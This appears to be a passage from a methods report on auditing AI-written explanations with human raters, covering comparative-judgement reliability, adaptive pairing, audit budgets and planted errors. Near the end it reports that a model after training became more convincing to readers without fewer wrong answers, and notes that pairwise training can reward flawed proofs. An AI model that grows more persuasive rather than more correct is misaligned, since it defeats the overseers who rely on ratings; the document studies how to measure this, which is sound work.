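where $SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. Its median was .91. Split-halves reliability is the correlation between scores from two random halves of the judges, and its median was .79. Most of the gap arises because each half has only half the data. The usual correction, $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, raises .79 to .88.

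These are good figures, but reaching them takes a lot of work. Kinnear and colleagues consider ten comparisons per text generally sufficient, which means judges read each text at least ten times. The figures also describe the reliability of a whole panel's scale, so they don't show that a single choice is reliable.

#### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little because the result is predictable. Adaptive comparative judgement therefore uses earlier results to pair texts of similar quality. Its advocates reported very high reliability from fewer comparisons, and this reliability was often higher than that of conventional marking.

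Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that the method can produce reliabilities above .8 from random data. If all the texts are equally good, half of them still win their first comparison by luck, and the software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. The two groups rarely meet again, so few later comparisons can show that they are equally good. The statistical model treats the early luck as a real difference and spreads the scores too far apart.

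Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. Reliability was .97 with adaptive pairing, but .82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only .70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with examiners' marks than the adaptive scores did, so the .97 wasn't a sign of more accurate scores.

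Hamilton and Tawn (2024) report in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that the dispute led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and another to stop investigating an adaptive system of its own. They think these changes give up real gains in efficiency. They trace much of the distortion to how the usual software estimates scores, and propose a correction that largely removed it in simulations. Until others have tested such corrections on AI explanations, a developer who uses adaptive pairing should also collect some random pairs and calculate reliability from those.

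#### What pairing removes

Suppose a rater would give explanation 1 a score of $T_1 + b_1 + s + e_1$, where $T_1$ is the score it deserves, $b_1$ is the shared bias, $s$ is the rater's leniency and $e_1$ is random error. If the rater picks whichever explanation would score higher, the choice depends on

$$(T_1 - T_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (e_1 - e_2).$$

When a rater compares two explanations, their leniency cancels because it is the same for both. Fluency bias cancels only when the explanations are equally fluent.

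The one direct check on length is consistent with this. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher studied 150 English essays that one group of examiners had compared in pairs and another had marked. Very short essays did worse than others, and the link between length and scores was much the same with either method. Short essays may deserve lower scores, so this doesn't prove that examiners were biased, but comparing essays in pairs didn't remove whatever influence length had.

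Benton and Gallacher also tested whether seeing two essays together improves judgment. They turned the marks into artificial comparisons, in which the winner was whichever essay an examiner had given more marks. Scores from these comparisons predicted students' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from real comparisons did. The benefit of comparative judgement therefore seems to come from combining many judgments and adjusting for severity. The real comparisons took about as long as marking every essay three times, but predicted the other results only about as well as marking every essay twice.

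Comparing items in pairs may help less experienced raters more. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers judging students' short answers were right 73% of the time when they sorted answers into categories and 86% when they compared two answers. Part of that gap may come from guessing, which is right half the time when there are two options. But agreement beyond chance also rose, from .66 to .80.

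How well a rating design works for model raters depends on what they judge. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two model raters assessed AI-written advice. On the main measure, their judgments correlated at .71 when they made direct comparisons and .36 when they scored each piece separately. At those correlations, reaching a reliability of .8 would take about seven separate scores but fewer than two comparisons. For the overall quality of the advice, however, separate scores were already fairly reliable.

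For training, pairwise comparisons are a sensible default when raters differ in severity. But a rater who has to choose between two invalid proofs will still pick one, and training will reward the model for it. The developer should therefore also ask raters whether each explanation contains a flaw, and should not reward a winning explanation if a check confirms that it has one.

### A design for audit

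An auditor who wants to know how good a model's explanations are on average doesn't need an accurate rating of each one, and so can collect far fewer ratings per explanation and cover more explanations.

| What the auditor does | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Spreads ratings over many explanations | Tested on machine translations |
| Spreads ratings over many raters | Inference from the formulas, with mixed results for translations |
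| Has the same raters judge both models on the same questions | Tested on machine translations |
| Allows for differences between raters in significance tests | Tested on other kinds of ratings |
| Plants errors among sound explanations | Tested on AI explanations |
| Corrects the result for rater error | Inference |

Take the invented components again, with .40 for explanations, .10 for raters and .50 for the residual. If $n_e$ explanations and $n_r$ raters produce $N$ ratings in total, with the work shared equally, the standard error of the model's mean score is

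$$\sqrt{\frac{.40}{n_e} + \frac{.10}{n_r} + \frac{.50}{N}}.$$

An auditor who can afford 500 ratings could use them in several ways.

| Explanations | Ratings of each | Raters in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | .16 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | .15 |
| 100 | 5 | 25 | .09 |
| 500 | 1 | 25 | .08 |

Spreading the same number of ratings over both explanations and raters halves the standard error, although training 25 people costs more than training five. Most of the improvement comes from the additional raters. With only five, the auditor is largely measuring how strict those five people happen to be. If training had removed nearly all differences in strictness, as it did in the California science assessment, the number of explanations would matter more.

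With only one rating per explanation, as in the last row, the auditor can't tell how often raters disagree, so they should send a small random sample of explanations to a second rater. ETS did this with 5% of responses in one case study. ETS also suggests limiting how many of one test taker's answers any rater scores. An audit could similarly limit the share of one model's explanations that any rater scores.

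#### Comparing two models

If separate panels of five raters each score 100 explanations by one model, the difference between the models' mean scores has a standard error of .22. If the same five people rate both models' explanations, the standard error falls to .10, because each rater's severity affects both means equally and cancels out. This works only if each rater judges the same share of both models' explanations. A rater who scores 80 explanations by one model and 20 by the other will still distort the comparison.

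A rater's liking for a particular model doesn't cancel. If .02 of the residual comes from such preferences, as in the earlier example, the standard error with the same five raters is .13 instead of .10.

Riley and colleagues tested these choices by repeatedly drawing simulated studies from their translators' real ratings. They measured how often a second study would put systems in the same order wherever the first had found significant differences. Rankings were far more stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document than when translations were assigned without restriction. For German, this roughly doubled the probability that the second study would match the first. Giving each translator equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, generally helped less. So both models in an audit should answer the same questions, and one rater should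 judge both answers to each question.

With a fixed budget, rating each translation once was also consistently better than rating half as many twice. Dividing the work equally among translators gave more stable rankings for German, but for Chinese the rankings were more stable when a few translators did most of the work. The Chinese result is less surprising because severity had already canceled out of these rankings. The translators were also experienced professionals, and Riley and colleagues studied only rankings, so an auditor can learn little from the results about how many raters are needed to estimate one model's absolute quality.

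#### When five or ten ratings are too few

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to contradict the advice to rate each explanation once. They found that for many common measures, even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for reliable significance tests. Their simulations, based on people's ratings of toxic and offensive posts, compared an ideal model with a slightly worse one. On one measure, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item to show a significant difference. They note that test sets with 25,000 to 50,000 ratings are rare.

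The conflict mostly comes from what they measured. Their models predicted ratings, and the measure that needed 25 ratings per item was the average distance between a model's predictions and people's average rating of each item. A distance can't be negative, so random error in an item's average doesn't cancel out across items and can hide a small difference between models. Another measure counted the items on which each model came closer, and there more items helped more than extra ratings per item. When an auditor averages scores across explanations, the errors do cancel, so the ratings can be spread over many explanations. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model rater can predict people's verdicts on individual explanations may need dozens of ratings for each one.

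The simulations also treated ratings as independent, although one person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for raters' behavior makes differences between models look less significant, so studies need larger budgets. In the invented audit, with 500 explanations and five raters, a formula that assumes independent ratings gives a standard error of about .04, when the correct figure is .15.

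### Planting errors to measure what raters miss

A small standard error doesn't help if raters overlook most flaws. To find out how many they overlook, an auditor can take explanations that experts have checked carefully, put a known error into each, and mix them with the ordinary work. If raters find 60 of 100 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{.60 \times .40}{100}} = .10,$$

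or plus or minus 10 percentage points. This assumes 100 separate tests. If five people each look at the same 20 errors, their results will be related, because some errors are harder to see than others. With a correlation of .3 between two people's results for the same error, the margin grows to about 14 points.

The auditor also has to measure false alarms by showing the original, sound explanations to different raters, because otherwise raters who are merely suspicious will look careful.

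An auditor who plants an error in an explanation should carry it through to the end, as a model that had made the mistake would. If the auditor changes a number in only one line, the later lines will contradict it, and contradictions were the easiest planted errors to notice in Park and colleagues' experiment. Planted errors should also be fairly rare, since raters who notice that half of the explanations are flawed will probably look harder than usual.

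### Correcting the audit for rater error

Once the auditor knows how often raters reject wrong answers and right ones, it is possible to estimate how many answers are really wrong. Call these rates $D$ and $F$. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, raters will reject a share $R = pD + (1-p)F$ of them overall. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{R - F}{D - F}.$$

The people who saw a full reasoning trace in Palod and colleagues' study rejected 45% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones. Suppose that similar raters reject 30% of the answers in an audit. Then the estimated share of wrong answers is

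$$\frac{.30 - .24}{.45 - .24} = .29.$$

The 29% is close to the uncorrected 30% only by coincidence. If raters had rejected 35%, the estimate would be 52%. Each one-point change in the rejection rate moves the estimate by $1/.21$, or nearly five points.

This makes the estimate very imprecise. With 500 independent judgments, the 30% rejection rate has a margin of error of 4 points, but the 29% estimate has a margin of about 19 points, even if the auditor knows $D$ and $F$ exactly. If the auditor estimates them from 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the margin grows to 37 points, and the true share could be anything from zero to about two-thirds. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of the answers in the audit are right. The auditor should therefore use more right answers than wrong ones to estimate $D$ and $F$.

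Giving raters better evidence helps more than collecting more ratings. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who could check extracted facts against a full news article rejected 74% of wrong answers and 9% of right ones. With such raters, the same 500 judgments would give a margin of about 6 points. Raters with only the trace would need about ten times as many judgments for the same margin. Giving raters arguments on both sides wouldn't have helped in Palod and colleagues' study, where it left the gap between the two rejection rates at 21 points.

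#### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The correction assumes that raters reject a model's real errors as often as they reject the known ones. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) explain why knowing the raters' error rate isn't enough without an assumption like this. Suppose raters label 90% of items correctly, and an automated classifier agrees with them on 90%. The classifier could be perfect, with the raters wrong in every disagreement. Or it could be right only 80% of the time, if it makes all of the raters' mistakes and as many again of its own. Resnick and colleagues warn against assuming that the two sets of errors are unrelated. They also show that a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because a panel of three can reverse the order of two classifiers that a single rater would have ranked correctly.

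When errors are planted in explanations, the most likely problem is that they are too easy to detect. If an auditor planted equal numbers of contradictions and invented details, raters would detect 68% of them and wrongly reject 15.5% of sound explanations, at the rates Park and colleagues found. If raters then rejected 30% of a model's explanations, the auditor would estimate that 28% were flawed. But the most common real errors in that study were omissions, which readers reported only 39% of the time. If four-fifths of the model's flaws were omissions, raters would detect only about 45% of its flaws, and the correct estimate would be 49%.

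The auditor can reduce this problem by measuring detection separately for each type of error and weighting the types by how common they are in the model's own work. Adding real errors also helps, especially if they can be identified without relying on a reader to notice them. Wen and colleagues, for instance, could identify faulty programs by running a full set of tests. Errors that human experts found are less suitable on their own, because the ones they missed are probably harder to find.

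Detection rates also go out of date when the model changes. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, people rejected 59% of a model's wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. Suppose half the answers were wrong both before and after training, and people always rejected 20% of the right ones. An auditor who kept using the old detection rate would conclude that the share of wrong answers had fallen from 50% to 19%, when the model had only become more convincing. Every new version therefore needs new planted errors, based on its own explanations.

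An audit based on ratings can't work if raters reject faithful and unfaithful explanations equally often, as they may when they see only the text. $D - F$ is then zero, so the estimate is undefined no matter how many ratings the auditor collects. The auditor would have to measure faithfulness without ratings, for example with the prediction tests described earlier.
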